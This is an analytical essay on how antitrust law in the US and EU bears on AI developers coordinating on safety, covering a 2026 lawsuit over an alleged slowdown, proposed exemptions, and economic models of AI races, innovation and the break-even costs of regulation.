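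Some agreements are illegal per se, so courts don't consider their purpose or effects. Price-fixing is the standard example. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way, because bread gets more expensive whether four bakers agree on a price or agree to bake fewer loaves. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as a limit on output, since the developers would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

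In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. But it applied the rule of reason to the limit on televised college football, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, and it still struck the limit down. AI developers would struggle to argue that they need a similar exception, since each can sell a model without its rivals' consent.

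Even if a court judged an agreement to slow AI development under the rule of reason, the developers might still struggle to defend it on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defence. It reasoned that almost any product can be dangerous, so an exception for dangerous ones would in effect repeal the Sherman Act.

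The 1978 opinion in the engineers' case is the most damaging precedent for a private slowdown, because the developers' main argument is that competition makes AI dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't the developers' customers. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer. The developers would have to argue that the size of the danger makes AI different, and the 1978 opinion offers little support for that.

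### Article 101 of the EU treaty

European law addresses agreements to slow research more directly than US law does. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. An antitrust exemption passed by the US Congress would not protect American developers from these fines.

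The article also has an exception that American law lacks. Companies may keep a restrictive agreement if they prove that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition.

In 1999 the Commission applied the exception to an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing or importing the least energy-efficient models. The agreement removed some cheap machines from sale. The Commission accepted that this restricted competition, but it estimated that the environmental benefits were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

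An agreement to withhold AI models that help people make biological weapons might qualify on similar grounds. A general slowdown would be harder to justify because it would hold back the best models, whereas shoppers in 1999 could still buy the best washing machines.

### Four kinds of cooperation

The debate often treats all safety cooperation as one thing, but the legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

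| What developers do together | Example | Main danger to competition | Likely treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share threat information | One warns the others about accounts that are copying its model | Talks drift to prices or release dates | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
| Set a common safety test | All use the same test for help with biological weapons | The test excludes a rival's equally safe method | Rule of reason |
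| Agree not to release | All hold back any model that fails the test | Customers wait longer for better models | Serious risk of per se illegality |
| Agree to slow research | All halve the computing power they use for training | Better models arrive late or never | The same risk, though courts have seldom judged such agreements |

Even the safest of these makes company lawyers nervous. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that antitrust law had made members cautious about discussing how to detect Chinese developers copying their models through distillation, and that they had not discussed at all how to stop it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports this testimony and argues for a narrow exemption. Its authors drafted an early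 version of that proposal, so they have an interest in showing that the present law is a serious obstacle, but they concede that it presumably permits some of this sharing already.

A shared safety test becomes legally risky when companies use it to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel conduit companies recruited about 230 new members to vote at a fire-safety association's meeting, where a proposal to approve plastic conduit lost by four votes. The association's rules allowed this, but the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Allied Tube. It explained that antitrust law tolerates private standards when they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested companies from controlling the result. If four AI developers wrote a safety test that only their own kind of model could pass, a newcomer could cite this case against them.

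A joint delay in releasing models carries more legal risk, even when its safety purpose is obvious. A recent executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before release. Just Security describes companies that might want to give it longer. If only one developer allowed 90 days, it would release its model two months after its rivals. If all of them promised 90 days, none would fall behind the others, and the government would have more time to find dangers. But the promise would also be an agreement among competitors to keep their products off the market for two extra months.

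Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a more detailed scheme for such delays. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which stop developing similar models until someone has investigated the danger and reduced it to an agreed level. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme. There is little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and the risk is highest if the companies formally agree to pause. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

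The scheme illustrates why lawyers can't easily structure a pause to avoid antitrust liability. A pause needs clear commitments, verification and penalties because participants have incentives to cheat, and a plaintiff would use those same features to prove an agreement.

### Carmakers and pollution controls

The closest precedents for an agreement to slow research come from the car industry. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies had shared their patents on these devices without charging royalties. According to the government, they had also agreed to introduce new devices only on common dates, so that none could gain by being first.

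The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and the case ended that autumn in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. It barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents on the technology for free. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether the alleged conspiracy had happened or what legal test applied to it. The decree therefore shows what the Justice Department considered illegal but doesn't bind a judge in an AI case.

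The European Commission reached a full decision in a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen sold diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A larger tank allowed a car to use more AdBlue and emit less nitrogen oxide. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from the companies met regularly and agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that these agreements assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so.

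The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because this was its first cartel decision based only on a limit on technical development, without price fixing or division of customers. A second group of companies that made a similar agreement could not expect the same discount. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as standardizing the shape of the tank's filler opening.

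In both cases carmakers were accused of holding back equipment that protected the public, whereas AI developers say they would hold back products that endanger it. This moral difference is important and might help the developers use the European exception, but an American court that followed *Professional Engineers* would probably disregard it.

The 2021 decision also suggests that agreeing on common safety tests carries antitrust risk. If four developers agree that 30 days of testing is enough, none of them will win customers by testing for 60. A minimum standard avoids this problem if it leaves companies free to do more. The carmakers would have been safe had they agreed only on a minimum tank size.

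### Lobbying and government orders

Competitors may jointly lobby a government for a rule even if their aim is to harm rivals. The Supreme Court established this immunity for petitioning in 1961, when it protected a publicity campaign by railways for laws that would hurt truckers. A 1965 case, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, is closer to the dispute over AI. Large coal companies and a union had allegedly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to require firms selling coal to a federal agency to pay a minimum wage that small mines could not afford. The Court held that this joint lobbying was lawful even if its purpose was to eliminate competition.

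Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore campaign together for a licensing law that would bankrupt every startup, and antitrust law would not stop them. Opponents would have to persuade the legislature. The immunity doesn't cover a private agreement that the companies make while they wait for the law. It also didn't protect the steel companies in *Allied Tube*, which argued that many local governments routinely adopted the association's code. The companies had voted in a private body, and the Court treated their votes as private conduct.

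A second immunity protects conduct that a state directs. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed a California programme that made raisin growers withhold part of their crop to keep prices up. If the growers had arranged this themselves, it would have been an ordinary cartel. Later cases require a clear state policy and active state supervision. California's rules on wine prices failed the supervision requirement in 1980, because producers set the prices and the state enforced them without reviewing whether they were reasonable.

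Under these tests, California could probably limit training and have its own officials set and check the limit, but it could not tell developers to agree on a limit themselves and then enforce the one they chose. Congress has more freedom because it can override the Sherman Act with a later statute. Felstead considers a statutory duty to stop at specified capability thresholds the cleanest solution, since obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy.

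Informal approval from federal officials does not exempt an agreement from antitrust law. During the Depression, large oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and they later argued that officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity, because they had not obtained approval in the way Congress required. AI developers who agreed to slow down at a White House meeting would be in much the same position.

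### The proposals of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei recognised the antitrust problem. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that he wanted the US government to mediate discussions between the companies "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials would not need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

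No agency can fully grant such a waiver. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but that promise doesn't bind customers, competitors or state attorneys general. Congress would have to change the law to protect the companies from suits by all of them.

Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Stan dates that remark to two days after the essay. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the existing talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind the next day.

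Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, made his remark about barriers to entry at Georgetown University on 15 September. Godoy reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The exemption would let companies already protected by regulation collude legally.

That is a good reason to be wary of the combination, though Ferguson's argument is weaker against a company that wants an exemption only until a compulsory rule replaces it. Ferguson added that President Trump would set federal policy on AI. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and its headline suggests that the rest of the administration shared Ferguson's suspicion.

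### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The lawsuit followed on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which made the subscriptions worth less. They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the court had not certified a class by 3 October, so other subscribers had nothing to claim yet.

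The complaint relies on public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the proposal, the other executives' replies as the acceptance and Lehane's remark as the confirmation. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false, and under *Professional Engineers* they don't need to.

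The plaintiffs also framed their case to avoid the immunity for petitioning the government. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They are challenging what the companies allegedly agreed to do without it.

#### Was there an agreement?

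*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps the plaintiffs. In that case, a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each distributor could see that the others had received it, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court held that companies can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to a common plan, even if they never discuss it directly with each other.

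But the distributors acted on the letter, and its terms were specific. Saying that AI should develop more slowly is different from promising to slow down, and none of the remarks that Huamani and Stan quote contains a date, a limit on training or a consequence for breaking a deal. Altman's statement is also ambiguous, because the work he wanted to start was "providing this confidence", which could mean testing models more openly.

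Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must include facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Lehane's confirmation is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it concerns actual talks. The case against SpaceXAI is weaker than the others, since Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners in those talks. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs could demand internal records of the talks, which might show whether the companies made an agreement.

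#### Were subscribers harmed?

Proving harm may be harder. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared, too soon for a slowdown to have made much difference to anyone's subscription. To win damages, they will have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. A gap between releases would not be enough evidence, because developers also slow down when they are short of chips, an experiment fails or the government wants to examine a model.

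If a customer pays $20 a month and the court finds that a six-month slowdown reduced the value of the service by 10 percent, the customer's loss would be $12, or $36 after tripling. That is too little to justify an individual lawsuit, but with 10 million customers the total would be $360 million. The total depends on the 10 percent figure, which the plaintiffs would need an expert to defend.

The subscribers have two advantages. First, they are direct customers, so they are better placed than the farmers who sued the carmakers over smog damage to their crops after the 1969 decree. An appeals court denied those farmers damages because their losses were too remote from competition in pollution controls. Second, an injunction requires only a threatened loss, so the subscribers could stop an agreement before it cost them anything. An injunction that prevented the developers from coordinating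 at all would also matter more to them than $360 million would.

### The Banks–Schiff exemption

Congress was considering an exemption before Amodei's essay. On 13 July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed one as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The risks listed in its text (Congressional Record, 2026) include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models by countries such as China, and AI that people can no longer control. The amendment also covers AI that improves itself in a way that creates a reasonable risk of the other dangers.

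The amendment has two main parts. The first would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks in good faith. Under the second, companies could jointly delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI if they first notified the Attorney General in writing, describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not need the Attorney General's approval, but the Attorney General could ask a court to block the restriction. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk.

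The second part could cover much of what Amodei wanted, including slower research, but some of its wording is loose. One clause says that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts, but the clause doesn't mention the exemption for delays. The amendment also sets no maximum length for a delay. The requirement that safety be the only purpose would still rule out an agreement on price. However, the government would have to keep the notices secret, so customers and smaller developers might never learn about a delay, which would make it hard to challenge in court.

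The wording may also protect less than its supporters hope. It exempts the exchange of "information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, but a court could question whether that covers carrying out the delay.

The senators introduced a stand-alone bill on 23 July. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention coordinated delays. It quotes supporters including Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and several AI safety groups. Rinehart, who estimated the costs of New York's AI law, also supports the bill, so it appeals to some people who dislike heavy regulation.

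The House version was an amendment from Representative Bob Latta. The House Rules Committee text would deny immunity if either the Attorney General or the FTC found that companies were acting in bad faith, whereas the Senate amendment mentions only the Attorney General. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. According to the lawsuit filed the next day, Congress had still not enacted an exemption.

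### Exemption, guidance or regulation

Researchers knew about the legal problem long before 2026. In a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield looked for ways to reconcile competition law with cooperation on AI safety. Anthropic had also asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination existing law allowed, a much smaller request than a waiver.

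Supporters of an exemption point to cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not obstruct genuine sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained uneasy, and 20 months later Congress passed a law saying that such sharing would not violate the antitrust laws. Felstead suggested in Lawfare in March 2026 that Congress could use that law as a model. It is a good model for warnings about hackers or stolen models but a poor one for a slowdown, because sharing a warning doesn't involve agreeing to sell less.

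Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One feared that Congress would write rules into a statute that technology would soon make obsolete, while agencies could revise guidance more easily. The same expert doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition after *Professional Engineers*. Only one expert whose answer the Chamber published was open to an exemption. The Chamber published the answers anonymously, and the panel wasn't a random sample of antitrust lawyers.

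The agencies can write new guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them. CEI, a free-market research group that wants specific guidance on AI safety, criticised the decision. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public for advice on new guidelines, as Singh describes. Guidance could reassure companies about sharing information about threats and running common tests, but it could not make an agreement to slow research lawful if a court considered that agreement illegal per se.

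In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing procedures give the companies more room to coordinate than the dispute suggests. One is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months. But the antitrust agencies can choose to work faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about cooperation during the pandemic within seven days. Even a favourable letter would not have prevented the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing.

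A 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers some protection against private lawsuits. Under it, courts must judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that register a project owe actual rather than triple damages if they lose. A Just Security article describes the law as a poor fit for informal and urgent work. It fits a slowdown even less well, because it generally does not protect promises not to do separate research.

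One of the Chamber's experts opposed both an antitrust exemption and relying on the companies, and wanted the government to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs. Hanley and Rao proposed a way to structure safety talks, but only as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Under a compulsory limit, the companies would no longer decide the pace of development, and any developer that thought the limit unfair could challenge the regulator in court.

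## Effects on prices, innovation and safety

In the earlier worked example, losing one of four developers would reduce consumer surplus by about $3.9 billion a year, from $32 billion to $28.1 billion. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most users would have paid for a service and what they did pay. About $2.75 billion of the loss goes to the three remaining developers as higher earnings before fixed costs. The other $1.1 billion benefits no one, because some customers buy less. Premise 5 holds if losses like these, together with any harm to innovation, exceed the rule's safety benefits.

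Losing a developer can hurt users even if prices stay the same. A hospital that preferred the fourth developer's model must settle for its second choice. Companies that build products on frontier models also lose bargaining power, because their threat to switch is less convincing when there are fewer developers to choose from. If a legal-software company spends $8 of each $20 subscription on a model and the model's price rises by 25 percent, the company loses $2, a sixth of the $12 it had left for everything else.

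### Prices and new releases

The price of a given level of capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, but customers have mostly used the savings to buy better models. The average price they paid stayed roughly flat, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). The median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, according to a passage from the published study that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Losing a competitor could therefore hurt users more by slowing improvement than by raising prices.

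Competition explains only part of the fall in price, because better algorithms and chips would have cut costs even for a monopolist. In the worked example, when the cost of serving a customer falls by $1, the price falls by 80 cents with four developers, 75 cents with three and 50 cents with a monopolist. Going from four developers to three costs customers only 5 cents of each dollar saved.

Open-weight models cost 90 percent less than closed ones of equal measured intelligence, according to a December 2025 version of the same study by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues. However, they limit prices more in the middle of the market than at the top. In the model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, a closed developer facing an open competitor does best to cut prices for mid-range users, while the users who value AI most stay with premium models. A rule that removed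 open models would therefore probably raise mid-range prices first.

Demirer and colleagues also made a preliminary estimate that use falls by slightly more than 1 percent when the price rises by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 10 percent price rise would reduce sellers' revenue by about 1 percent and their cost of serving customers by 10 percent. Raising prices therefore looks profitable in the short run, which suggests that developers are keeping prices low to win customers for later. They would have less reason to do so if a rule kept new competitors out.

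The evidence on release pace is less direct. The leading models change often, and *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that a new model reaches a stable level of use within weeks. Some releases take customers from competitors, while others mostly attract new users. A developer that releases late can therefore lose business, but nobody has measured how much sooner a developer releases a model because a competitor is about to release one.

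### Would three developers innovate less than four?

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention replaces a product the monopolist already profits from. If a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $12 billion from a better one, developing the better model gains it $2 billion a year. A newcomer that developed the better model might earn only $7 billion a year competing against the monopolist's old one, but all $7 billion would be a gain.

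Under Arrow's argument, going from four developers to three would slightly reduce each firm's incentive to innovate. If the firms are equal in size, rivals serve three-quarters of the customers a better model could attract when there are four firms and two-thirds when there are three, so each firm still has good reason to innovate.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought large firms with some protection from competition were often better at innovating because their profits paid for research. In the worked example, however, a long approval process leaves each surviving firm only $250 million a year more for research, because the delay uses up most of its extra earnings.

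The market also loses one independent attempt at each problem. If each firm has a 30 percent chance of making a certain breakthrough in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent with four firms and 66 percent with three. To make up the difference, the extra money would have to raise each remaining firm's chance to 38 percent.

In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors combined two effects of competition on innovation. More competition makes firms with similar technology innovate faster to escape it, but a firm far behind may give up if competition would take most of the profit from catching up. Using British companies' patents and profit margins, Aghion and his co-authors found that innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition, a pattern known as an inverted U.

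Under this theory, losing the fourth developer removes a reason for the leaders to hurry if it was close to them, but barely changes their pace if it was years behind. Aghion and his co-authors measured competition by profit margins rather than by counting firms, so their curve can't show whether four is above or below the best number of firms.

Market concentration could increase the safety research that companies do themselves, because less of the benefit would go to competitors. Trout argues that developers invest too little in this research, since they pay large costs in advance and others can use the results. Suppose a new method costs $120 million and saves the industry $400 million, divided equally among the firms. With four firms, the inventor would save $100 million and wouldn't pay for the method, but with three it would save $133 million, enough to justify the cost.

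Heavy regulation could reduce research outside the frontier developers. A university team can download an open-weight model, study its internal workings and repeat an experiment years later without asking anyone. With a closed model, the team depends on the developer, which may refuse access or withdraw the model before another team can check the result. A ban on open release would therefore harm this research much more than the loss of one closed developer out of four. A licensing law could limit that harm by requiring developers to give independent researchers access to their models.

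### More competitors, more risk

The main economic argument for accepting concentration is that competition can make developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

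Each team also has a degree of enmity *e* towards the others. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a competitor is worth *se*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the two effects balance:

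*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

This holds when *μ* is less than *en*; otherwise every team chooses complete safety. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the probability of disaster is 75 percent with four teams and 67 percent with three. The risk is higher with four because each team is less likely to win without cutting corners and so has less to lose by cutting them.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In its model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Firms may race even when they expect the result to do more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a competitor would hurt them too. Bueno de Mesquita adds in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that companies may want common rules because these relieve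 the pressure to cut safety. A developer could therefore support regulation for a reason other than capture.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between developers through the period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so the figures are illustrations of how the number of developers affects the risk rather than forecasts.

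Gan's more useful comparison is with a common limit on the share of computing each developer may use for capability research. The limit that best serves the three developers' joint interests reduces the risk from 75 to 6 percent, while removing the fourth developer reduces it by only 6 percentage points. If the model is roughly right, supporters of safety should care much more about the limit than about the number of firms.

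### When the race argument fails

More teams can also reduce the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' own model. This happens when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than the advantage from cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

| Model and assumptions | Risk with four developers | Risk with three |
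|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues: no team knows any capability, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 75% | 67% |
| Armstrong and colleagues: every team knows all capabilities, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 75% |
| Armstrong and colleagues: each team knows only its own, *μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 1.25% | 1.6% |
| Gan: racing developers | 81% | 75% |

The teams in that model choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily. If disaster is unlikely, both firms race. If it is likely enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, because each firm would rather pause than risk losing all its future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can't see each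 other's progress.

This result weakens the case for concentration where the danger is large and both firms know it. It weakens that case less if executives underestimate the danger, or if most of the harm would fall on people other than their shareholders. The model has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether four could restrain themselves.

Being first may also be worth less than the race models assume. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may wait for a competitor to deploy first and learn from its mistakes, which can lead to too little entry rather than a rush to deploy. The Civitas Institute argues that competition can improve safety if customers understand the risks of each product. This is plausible when the customers themselves are harmed, as with bad medical advice, but much less plausible when the harm falls on other people, as when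 a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

Safety may depend on how far apart competitors are as well as how many there are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. A rule that left three developers in the market but put one far behind could therefore make that developer more reckless.

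Gan also found that openness could remove the race. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign developers can also read what they publish. Still, a safety rule meant to control the incentive to race might strengthen it by discouraging publication.

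### Waiting when harm is irreversible

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give another reason to go slowly that doesn't depend on a race. They consider a technology that speeds up economic growth but might turn out to be very harmful, in which case some industries that have adopted it can't return to their old technology. Waiting gives society time to learn whether the technology is harmful.

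In one illustration, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and if one does happen, it comes after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8 percent. A disaster does damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the technology cannot then stop using it. If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, the safest industries should adopt it after about 18 years and the last after about 40.

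A more powerful technology can justify a longer wait, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and its future benefits are so large that a delay takes away only a small part of them. If growth rises to 3.8 percent instead, adoption should begin after about 9 years but finish only after almost 60.

In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman examine two remedies, taxes on use and temporary bans in the most dangerous industries, and neither requires fewer developers. For example, a government could ban AI from power-station controls for ten years without limiting how many companies sell it to accountants.

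The case for waiting also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society might learn more from early use, which would favour experiments in a few industries. They left the effects of market structure for later work, so their results can't show whether a market with three developers is safer than one with four.

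### Weak rules that backfire

A rule can also impose costs without making anyone safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for customers. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety.

The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to three cases, in arbitrary units, assuming that the developer and the adapting company split the revenue equally and have the same costs. In the second case, the law requires only the adapting company to reach a safety level of 0.4. In the third, the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapting company 1.

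| | No rule | Weak rule on the adapting company | Stronger rules on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety when the developer finishes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the final product | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Adapting company's profit | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe. The developer knows that its customer must now reach 0.4 whatever happens, so it stops paying for safety and leaves the whole cost to the customer. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule has this effect however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

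When rules cover both the AI developer and the startup that uses its model, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Without the rules, neither would invest that much in safety, because it couldn't trust the other to do its part. The economic model includes only one developer and no new entrants, so it leaves out the effect on concentration. It suggests that exempting frontier developers and regulating only the startups that use their models could harm competition and safety. The American state laws avoid this by placing their main duties on the largest developers.

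Rules on frontier developers can also lose part of their effect if developers respond by speeding up capability research. In Gan's model, when required safety work rose from 5 to 25 percent of each developer's computing, racing developers also raised the share they devoted to capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk still fell, from 75 to about 54 percent, but by less than it would have if they had not sped up.

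### A break-even calculation

Suppose concentration costs users *C* dollars a year, and a rule makes a catastrophe that would cost *L* dollars less likely. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by

Δ*p* = *C*/*L*

If users lose $4 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, its annual probability must fall by 0.4 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, to offset the users' loss.

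The $4 billion covers only prices and output in a small example market. Slower progress could cost users much more. If better models raise AI's annual value to users by $80 billion every year, a permanent six-month lag costs them $40 billion a year, and a five-year lag costs them $400 billion a year.

| Yearly cost to users | Catastrophe costing $10 billion | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
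| $4 billion | 40 points | 0.4 points | 0.004 points |
| $40 billion | Impossible | 4 points | 0.04 points |
| $400 billion | Impossible | 40 points | 0.4 points |

People who disagree about AI rules often disagree about how large a harm the rules would prevent. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that does just over $1 billion of property damage. To break even, a rule that cost users $4 billion a year would have to prevent about four such incidents a year. Someone worried about human extinction would consider even $100 trillion, less than a year of the world's output, far too low an estimate of the harm.

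They also start from very different probabilities, which limit how much risk a rule can remove. Gan cites a group of forecasters who in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.37 percent a year. At that rate, even a rule that removed all the risk would not justify a $4 billion cost if the loss were $1 trillion. If the loss were $100 trillion, removing about one percent of the risk would be enough. The 75 percent over 18 months in Gan's main scenario is equivalent to about 60 percent a year, at which almost any effective rule would justify its cost.

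How long each effect lasts also matters. If a rule reduces the risk for 5 years but the market stays concentrated for 20, the yearly reduction must be four times as large to justify the rule as it would if the reduction also lasted 20 years, ignoring interest. Supporters who expect the dangerous period to be short should therefore worry about whether new developers can enter the market afterwards. However, counting the developers' extra $2.75 billion as a benefit to society would lower the initial cost estimate from $4 billion to about $1 billion.

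A comparison of two rules should count only the extra safety that the stricter one provides. Suppose a strict licence lowers the yearly risk of a $1 trillion loss by 0.5 percentage points and leaves three developers, while a lighter rule lowers it by 0.4 points and leaves four. The licence prevents $1 billion more expected damage each year than the lighter rule but costs users $4 billion more. The lighter rule is therefore the better choice, even though the licence would be better than no rule.

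## Bottlenecks and democratic control of AI infrastructure

The break-even calculation leaves out a harm that is hard to put a monetary value on. If hospitals, armies and courts depend on a few companies' models, those companies gain power over people who never chose them and can't vote them out. That power depends less on market share than on how easily customers could leave.

A company holds a bottleneck position when it controls something that others need and can't readily replace. A company that sells 60 percent of the world's AI translation has little power over customers who can move to a competitor in an afternoon, while one with 2 percent of the market may have a lot of power over a hospital whose records system works with no other model.

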